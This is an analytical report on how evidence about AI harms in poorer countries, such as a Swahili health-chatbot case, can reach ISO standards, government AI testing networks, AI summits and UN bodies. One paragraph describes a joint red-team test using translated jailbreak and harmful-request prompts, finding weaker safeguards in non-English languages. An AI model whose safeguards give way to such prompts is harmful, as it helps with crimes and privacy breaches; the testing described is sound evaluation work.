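Nearly every government is a member of the ITU. This helps an NGO whose ministry will include it in the national delegation, but not one that criticises the ministry's software. Universities in poorer countries can join for about 2,000 Swiss francs a year. From 2018 to 2023, the ITU and the World Health Organization ran a group on AI for health that anyone could join, which discussed how to test medical AI.

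Of the standards bodies, the IEEE has the lowest barriers to participation. An engineer in Accra can join most of its working groups without asking her government, and the IEEE gives away several of its AI ethics standards. But a company that follows these standards is not presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. They matter only where a buyer, a regulator or the company itself chooses to use them.

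### What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate certify?

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard that companies are most likely to advertise, because they can get a certificate for it. It is a management system standard, which requires an organisation to set a policy on AI, make somebody responsible, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, and correct what goes wrong. An auditor checks whether the organisation does these things.

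The auditor does not have to find out how well the AI works. The Nairobi firm could hold a certificate even if its chatbot told a woman in labour to sweep up glass. The firm would need a procedure for assessing risks, but the assessment might never mention Swahili idioms. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received the certificate, which is evidence of how the company manages AI but reveals almost nothing about how Claude answers in Amharic.

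The certificate still has some value. The standard's controls include a way for outsiders to report harm, and an organisation that omits it has to justify leaving it out. If the firm had been certified, the nurse would probably have had somewhere to send her screenshots, and an auditor could later have asked what the firm had done about them, which is more than most complaints about chatbots get now.

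An accreditation body, usually one per country, approves the certification firms that audit companies. Anthropic's certifier was Schellman, an American firm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that nearly all the accreditation bodies active in this area are in the "Global North", as are the certifiers they approve and the organisations certified so far. They found minimal uptake in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, and India's accreditation body has only recently begun to adapt its rules.

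A firm in Nairobi that needs the certificate for a contract would therefore probably have to hire a foreign certifier or its local branch. If a government required the certificate for public tenders, small local firms might lose contracts to foreign firms that already had it. Patients would still not know whether anyone had tested the chatbot in their language. A ministry would do better to ask for test results, whether or not a firm has the certificate.

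### The network of government testers

Standards committees write methods, and government institutes try them on models. In November 2024, several of these institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later, its members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it.

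*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In February 2026 Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called his country the only member from the "Global South", according to Digital Watch. By income he was right, and the list had not changed by July. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also count Singapore as part of the Global South, though it is one of the richest countries in the world. They put the total at eleven members, while AISI lists ten.

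India, Brazil, South Africa and China are missing from the AI safety network. Kenya has a seat, but it differs from most of the others. Ambassador Thigo represented the country at the founding meeting, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, while Britain and the United States already had institutes with technical staff.

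Members have run several tests together. In an exercise led by Singapore and published in June 2025, they gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts were requests for private information, copyrighted text or help with crimes, or attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. A language model graded the responses, and people who knew the languages checked its grades. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Members later tested agents, also in several languages.

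Swahili was presumably on the list because Kenya took part, which is some evidence that a seat makes a difference. But Telugu was also on the list, and India is not a member. The prompts were translations, so they could test whether a model refused to help a thief in Swahili, but they were unlikely to test whether it understood that a "burst bottle" means a woman's waters have broken. A Kenyan midwife could have suggested that question if she had been consulted.

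The network does not appear to have a public procedure for NGOs to submit evidence or tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes its members as government bodies. Civil society organisations attended the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI, but being invited to a meeting does not entitle an NGO to have a test carried out.

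Groups without a seat can still propose tests. The British institute helps maintain Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for its Inspect software, and anyone can propose an addition. A group in Kano could submit 200 Hausa questions with a marking rule. If the maintainers accepted them, institutes and companies could run the test with little effort, though none would be obliged to. As with any published test, the group should also keep some questions unpublished.

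The network's guidance may be more useful to small groups than its meetings. In Seoul it completed its first document on good practice for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to show what it can do, and keeping logs. Three members also published their own advice. France's institute suggests that evaluators with little money first ask which decision a test will inform, then start with a light test. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole system instead of only the model inside it, which is the difficulty with the Kenyan clinics.

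Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the institutes look only at frontier models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use. Singapore's testing advice shows some interest in whole systems, but none of the joint tests seems to have examined a service that patients or farmers were using.

### Seats or staff?

Many writers on the subject want poorer countries to have more seats in standards bodies and government testing networks. Okolo and Raji argue that these countries must have a significant role in writing standards, especially at the start. Committees decide which subjects to cover at that stage, and a country that joins later can only comment on other people's choices. Okolo and Raji want newcomers to have funding and mentors, not only seats.

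The opposite view is that attendance without technical staff changes very little. The silence of India's experts supports this view. China gained influence by sending people for a long time, which also supports it. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* draws on more than two decades of data and finds that China is now the most active participant in ISO and the IEC. Few other countries could afford to copy this on the same scale, but an NGO or a small country needs to influence only one or two texts.

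Any national standards body can join SC 42, and those of DR Congo and Rwanda have done so. Seats there are less scarce than people who can read a draft and propose better wording. The government testing network chooses its own members, and India and Brazil do not have seats. Kenya has one but still needs staff.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes researcher Kristina Fort's proposal that government institutes lend their technical expertise to SC 42. She expects the institutes to work faster than the committee, although others may see them as less legitimate. Kenya belongs to the government testing network and has a national standards body, so one Swahili specialist could serve in both.

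The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI also wants its members' evidence to reach standard-setters. Urvashi Aneja said at its launch that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon. If the network's members shared one specialist to follow draft standards, they would not each have to follow the same drafts. At the rates assumed above, three years of the specialist's work on the language evaluation standard would cost about as much as one and a half places on the Cape Town fellowship.

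## Does this evidence reach the UN and the AI summits?

A midwife's test question can also reach an official text without going through a standards committee. Governments have held AI summits since 2023, and in 2026 the UN started a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting about governing it. None of these can give companies orders, but Kenya's health ministry will probably take a nurse who quotes the UN more seriously than one who quotes an NGO.

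| Forum | Who can attend | Who speaks | Who writes the text | What civil society got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | The public, with some exceptions | Leaders and company heads on the main stage, NGOs mostly in other sessions | Governments, with material from working groups | Company promises on usage data and languages, which it can claim only in part |
| UN scientific panel | Its 40 members | Its members | Its members, with UN staff helping | Citations, nearly all of groups in rich countries |
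| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Governments and other organisations | Governments for longest, NGOs in mixed sessions | The two ambassadors who chair it | Speaking time and some shared themes |

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, and South Korea and France hosted the next two. India was the first poorer country to host one. More than half a million people came to the summit in New Delhi, according to the South Centre, a Geneva think tank that belongs to the governments of developing countries.

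*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how civil society's access changed from one host to the next. Few civil society groups got into the Bletchley Park summit. The French organisers included NGOs in their steering committee and working groups, but restricted access to the main event. India put civil society sessions on the official programme and let the public in, but kept civil society out on the day the Prime Minister spoke. Heads of state and senior executives were there that day, and they were the people an NGO with evidence would most have wanted to meet.

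Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers invite NGOs to speak on panels but rarely let them set the agenda or take part in decisions. The main text from the New Delhi summit was a declaration that 92 countries, including the United States and China, had signed by March. It refers to several documents from the working groups, so NGOs in those groups had some chance of influencing it, while those that only held a session had very little.

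The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as NGOs, published the article. The article's main criticism is that nobody follows up on promises made at the summits. The summits have no secretariat, no open process for choosing hosts and no system for tracking earlier commitments. For example, an NGO might persuade companies at the 2027 summit in Geneva to test health chatbots in local languages. The United Arab Emirates, which says it will host in 2028, could then pick another theme, and nobody would be responsible for checking whether the companies had run the tests.

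The South Centre judges the New Delhi summit more favourably, praising it for putting developing countries' priorities first. Both judgements can be right, because those priorities were mostly access to AI, computing power and skills, and a summit can give these priority without helping anyone to check a model. TIME notes that the official company commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks.

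### Promises on usage and languages

The companies announced these two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. They agreed to publish anonymised, combined data on how people use their systems (Fortune, 2026) and to strengthen the testing of AI across languages and cultures.

TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine signatories: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* adds Amazon and the Canadian company Cohere. Neither list includes a Chinese developer, which is a serious gap because small firms may well choose Chinese open-weight models, one of which did badly on safety in AfriGuard.

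The usage data may not be what monitors need. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the data is meant to inform policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. A company could publish a good report on how Indian programmers use its model without revealing whether anyone asks it about pregnancy in Amharic.

It is hard to tell what the companies have delivered since February. They are supposed to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which is voluntary. Microsoft has published estimates of AI use by country in 2026, but it was already doing so before the summit, so the promise may not have changed anything. The language commitment is even harder to check from outside, because a company could test its model in three more languages and truthfully report progress without publishing the scores.

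An NGO network could do some of the missing follow-up by asking all 11 companies which languages they tested before their latest release, what they tested for and where the results are. It could then publish the answers, and name the companies that refused, before the Geneva summit. This would take one person a few weeks.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits the language commitment to years of research and advocacy. That is plausible, since the evidence of weaker safeguards was years old by then. But Jhalak Kakkar, one of the paper's writers, also co-wrote the Global Network Initiative's article and took part in this advocacy. India's government had its own reasons to want AI that works in Indian languages, and it may have pushed for the commitment without help from NGOs.

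### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, in the same resolution as the Global Dialogue. The Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The Assembly approved the first 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government.

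By nationality, eight members come from Africa, ten from Asia and the Pacific, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from Eastern Europe and 15 from the UN's group of Western and other countries. Africa's share of the seats is close to its share of the world's population. The Western group's share of the seats is about three times its share of the population, while Asia and the Pacific have a quarter of the seats and more than half of the people. Some members work outside their home countries. Adji Bousso Dieng, from Senegal, teaches at Princeton, and Rita Orji, from Nigeria, teaches in Canada.

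Some panel members have ties to civil society. Maria Ressa, one of the two chairs, co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler. Vukosi Marivate helped found Masakhane. Balaraman Ravindran's centre in Madras helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. An NGO in that network can therefore send its findings to a panel member it knows, which may work better than any official procedure.

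The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research and does not investigate complaints. It wrote its preliminary report (2026) in about three months. The report's 386 references include journal articles, unreviewed preprints, company announcements and news stories, so a lack of peer review does not disqualify an NGO's report. The panel cites the American Civil Liberties Union on wrongful arrests, Global Witness on TikTok and Romania's election, and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation on images of child abuse.

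None of the references seems to be a report by an NGO based in a poorer country. They do include research from such countries, such as a conference paper on a chatbot for community health workers in Rwanda. The panel had three months to write a global report, so its members probably relied on what they already knew. Two of the papers on languages have panel members, Anna Korhonen and Tuka Alhanai, among their authors.

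Local evidence would have strengthened parts of the report. The panel states that poorer countries are especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because they have less capacity to cope, but it cites a dataset of stereotypes in different languages, which is odd support for a claim about resilience. Ireri and colleagues argue the same point with figures on African health workers and electricity, but the panel does not cite their paper. It refers readers to the OECD's monitor and MIT's tracker for AI incidents, but both contain few African cases.

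The panel acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places. It also writes that evaluators have to examine the whole system in use, including its users, and not just the model, as Orembo and Eticas have been arguing. The panel took this second point from a paper on the reliability of AI agents rather than from an audit of a welfare office or a clinic, which suggests that researchers in the two areas reached the same conclusion separately.

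The panel is also not allowed to consider military uses of AI. Juelich's interviews about Boko Haram's use of chatbots came out in the same month as the report, too late to be cited there. The panel could use them next time only if it treats an insurgency's use of a commercial chatbot as non-military.

### How a finding about Tigrinya got into a UN report

One piece of evidence about a poorer country can be traced into the panel's text. It comes from a 2025 study by Hellina Hailu Nigatu and colleagues on machine translation for health care in low-resource languages such as Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The panel cites three of the errors: software translated smallpox as syphilis, gonorrhoea as diabetes, and a sentence about intravenous antibiotics as one about intravenous insecticides.

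The panel concludes from such examples that AI is not ready for high-stakes use unless somebody has adapted, constrained and tested it for the language and culture concerned. The nurse on the Kenyan coast would want to tell her health ministry almost exactly the same thing, and she can now cite 40 scientists appointed by the UN.

Nigatu is Ethiopian but did her doctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley, and the study appeared at one of the largest conferences on language software. A clinic in Tigray with the same list of errors in a spreadsheet would have been much less likely to reach the panel. The errors came from translation software, so they do not show how a frontier model answers a question in Tigrinya.

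The finding reached an official text, but neither the panel's report nor accounts of the Dialogue and the New Delhi commitments link a change in a company's model to evidence from a poorer country. Companies rarely explain why a model improved, so such evidence may have led to changes that outsiders don't know about.

An NGO can follow the same route. The panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue in May 2027, according to Mila, the Canadian AI institute founded by the panel's other chair, Yoshua Bengio. The panel also plans consultations and shorter briefs on particular subjects. If the ILINA Program and two midwives wrote up the Swahili case with a university early in 2027, the panel could cite their work, which it could not do with the nurse's screenshots alone.

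### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, universities and elsewhere. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Either way, NGOs could get into it more easily than into most meetings of governments.

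NGOs had several ways to be heard. The organisers held consultations from January and invited organisations as well as states to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. On the first morning, governments had a two-hour plenary, followed by a one-hour mixed session, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a keynote in the closing plenary for APC (2026), a network of civil society groups active in more than 60 countries. He told delegates he felt "a bit uneasy" because governments were rushing to design AI governance before they had got digital governance right.

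Sidgel (2026) writes in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* that he could attend the Dialogue in Geneva for Digital Rights Nepal because a project of the Global Network Initiative and a Delhi research centre supported him. He found the Dialogue useful, but thought it paid too little attention to the realities of developing countries, Indigenous communities and people with disabilities. He adds that many people in Nepal equate AI with ChatGPT, which is a reason to explain the subject there as well as in Geneva.

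Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, make five demands in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). The table compares these demands with CADE's account of the official summary.

| Demand | What it means | Closest theme in CADE's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End "AI extractivism" | Stop taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from poorer countries without giving them a say | None |
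| Apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" | Ask more of rich countries, as climate agreements do | None |
| End corporate impunity | Make companies answer for harm in their data and supply chains | None |
| Fair rules for data | Let poorer countries benefit from data as well | More investment in data |
| Global public computing power | Provide computing power that serves the public | More investment in computing power |

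CADE's account is short, so the full summary may come closer to some of these demands. But as one would expect, the themes that got through are ones governments and companies can agree on, such as more investment in computing power, whereas a demand to end corporate impunity has wealthy opponents.

A separate group of civil society participants wanted the summary to include more specific safeguards, including bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulative AI design, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. CADE's account of the summary mentions the protection of human rights and children, but no bans.

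The coalitions' five headings do not include a request for outsiders to be able to test models. That request might have been easier to win, since the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the chairs saw agreement on building "capacity, not access alone". A brief mention of the capacity to test AI in local languages would have fitted well with that agreement.

Getting a phrase into the summary would still have achieved only a little, because the summary describes a discussion and binds no government or company. The two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote it themselves. Governments did not have to approve it line by line, so the chairs could include a good idea that some governments disliked, but those governments can ignore it.

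### New York in May, and the review of the Compact

The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027. Its chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, whom the President of the General Assembly appointed in October. Participants from most poorer countries will need American visas, so an NGO should apply early and also send its evidence in writing.

The UN will also review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Governments adopted this agreement on digital cooperation in 2024, and it led to both the panel and the Dialogue. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) argues that the most important decision will be how much the review covers. It could check only progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, or it could also examine other arrangements, such as the network of government testers and the World AI Cooperation Organization,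 which China and 28 other countries founded in July. Those bodies choose their own members, so outsiders have few other chances to question them.

Schoemaker, who works for the UN's university, also wants governments to review one another's digital policies. These reviews could give NGOs a regular opportunity to submit evidence. Governments reviewing Kenya could ask whether its health ministry requires chatbot tests in Swahili, but they could not use the review to ask OpenAI about such tests.

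### A permanent record of AI harms

Venturini and Meira see the scientific panel as limited because research takes time and people are being harmed now. They propose a permanent mechanism to document such harm alongside the panel's work. With steady funding, journalists, unions, NGOs and affected communities would record cases to a shared standard. Formal channels would carry this evidence into international decisions before researchers agreed on it. The mechanism would include the UN's human rights procedures, with more money and stronger mandates.

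The existing procedures already accept evidence from NGOs, as the table shows.

| Procedure | What an NGO can send | Who is expected to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal Periodic Review, in which governments review each other's human rights records every few years | A short written submission | The government under review |
| Treaty bodies, committees of experts that monitor human rights treaties | A report on how well a country follows the treaty | The government |
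| Special procedures, independent experts on subjects such as health or privacy | A letter about a particular case | The government or company that the expert writes to, though neither can be forced to reply |

The nurse's best option is probably the third procedure, in which the UN's expert on the right to health could write to the Nairobi firm and the American developer, ask whether either had tested the chatbot in Swahili, and publish the letter with any replies. The other two procedures would put questions only to Kenya's government. The nurse would not need to go to court or find a newspaper first. But the expert is unpaid, covers health problems worldwide with a small staff, and has nobody who can work out whether a translation program or a model misread the sentence.

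So a new mechanism could add technical staff and a regular way to question companies. The proposal depends on how these would work, which Venturini and Meira do not explain.

Whoever verifies a case would have to confirm that the conversation took place, that the patient came to harm and that the AI system contributed to it. Doctors and midwives in the region can do most of the work of confirming the first two, but confirming the third requires the AI company's logs. If the mechanism published only fully verified cases, it would publish very few. It could instead label each case by how much of it had been confirmed, which would also make it harder for a rival company or a hostile government to plant a false one.

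A mechanism with five regional offices of four people each would cost $800,000 a year, assuming $40,000 per person. Secure storage and legal advice might bring that to $1 million. This is about 0.03% of the $3 billion Global Fund for AI that the Secretary-General has proposed, but that fund is meant for skills, data and computing power, and it does not exist yet. The scientific panel relies on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. A mechanism that criticised companies and governments would have more trouble keeping donors, so it would need several donors and multi-year grants.

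**What must companies answer?** International human rights law mainly binds states, and the UN's principles for business are voluntary. A modest rule would give a company 60 days to answer three questions: which model was running, what text it received and what the company has changed since. The answers would have settled most of the uncertainty in the clinic case without releasing anyone else's conversations. Only a law could compel a company to answer, probably a law in its home country or in a market it depends on. Without such a law, the mechanism could still publish a list of companies that had not replied.

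One region could test the proposal cheaply by collecting 50 cases in a year, sending the three questions to the companies involved and counting the replies.

### Guterres's deadline

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports his suggestion that agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight could be a starting point.

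This is the best opening so far for the kind of evidence that NGOs collect. A framework that made governments share incidents would need people to find them, and common test methods would need people to write the Swahili questions. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the same summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Leaders seldom mention testing. The summit's final appeal asked for investment in AI capacity in the "Global South", and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips. Local evaluators could also use these if the organisers reserved some time for them.

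The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must be held accountable, and compared them with the makers of aircraft and medicines. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems.

The framework is still far from having the force of aviation rules. An airline cannot fly a new aircraft until a regulator approves it, and regulators got that power from national laws, which a UN speech cannot replace. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the work of persuading governments. The United States will be the hardest to persuade. At the New Delhi summit, the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." If the United States stays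 out, the framework could still bind the leading American developers in the countries where they sell their models, but only if those countries write it into law.
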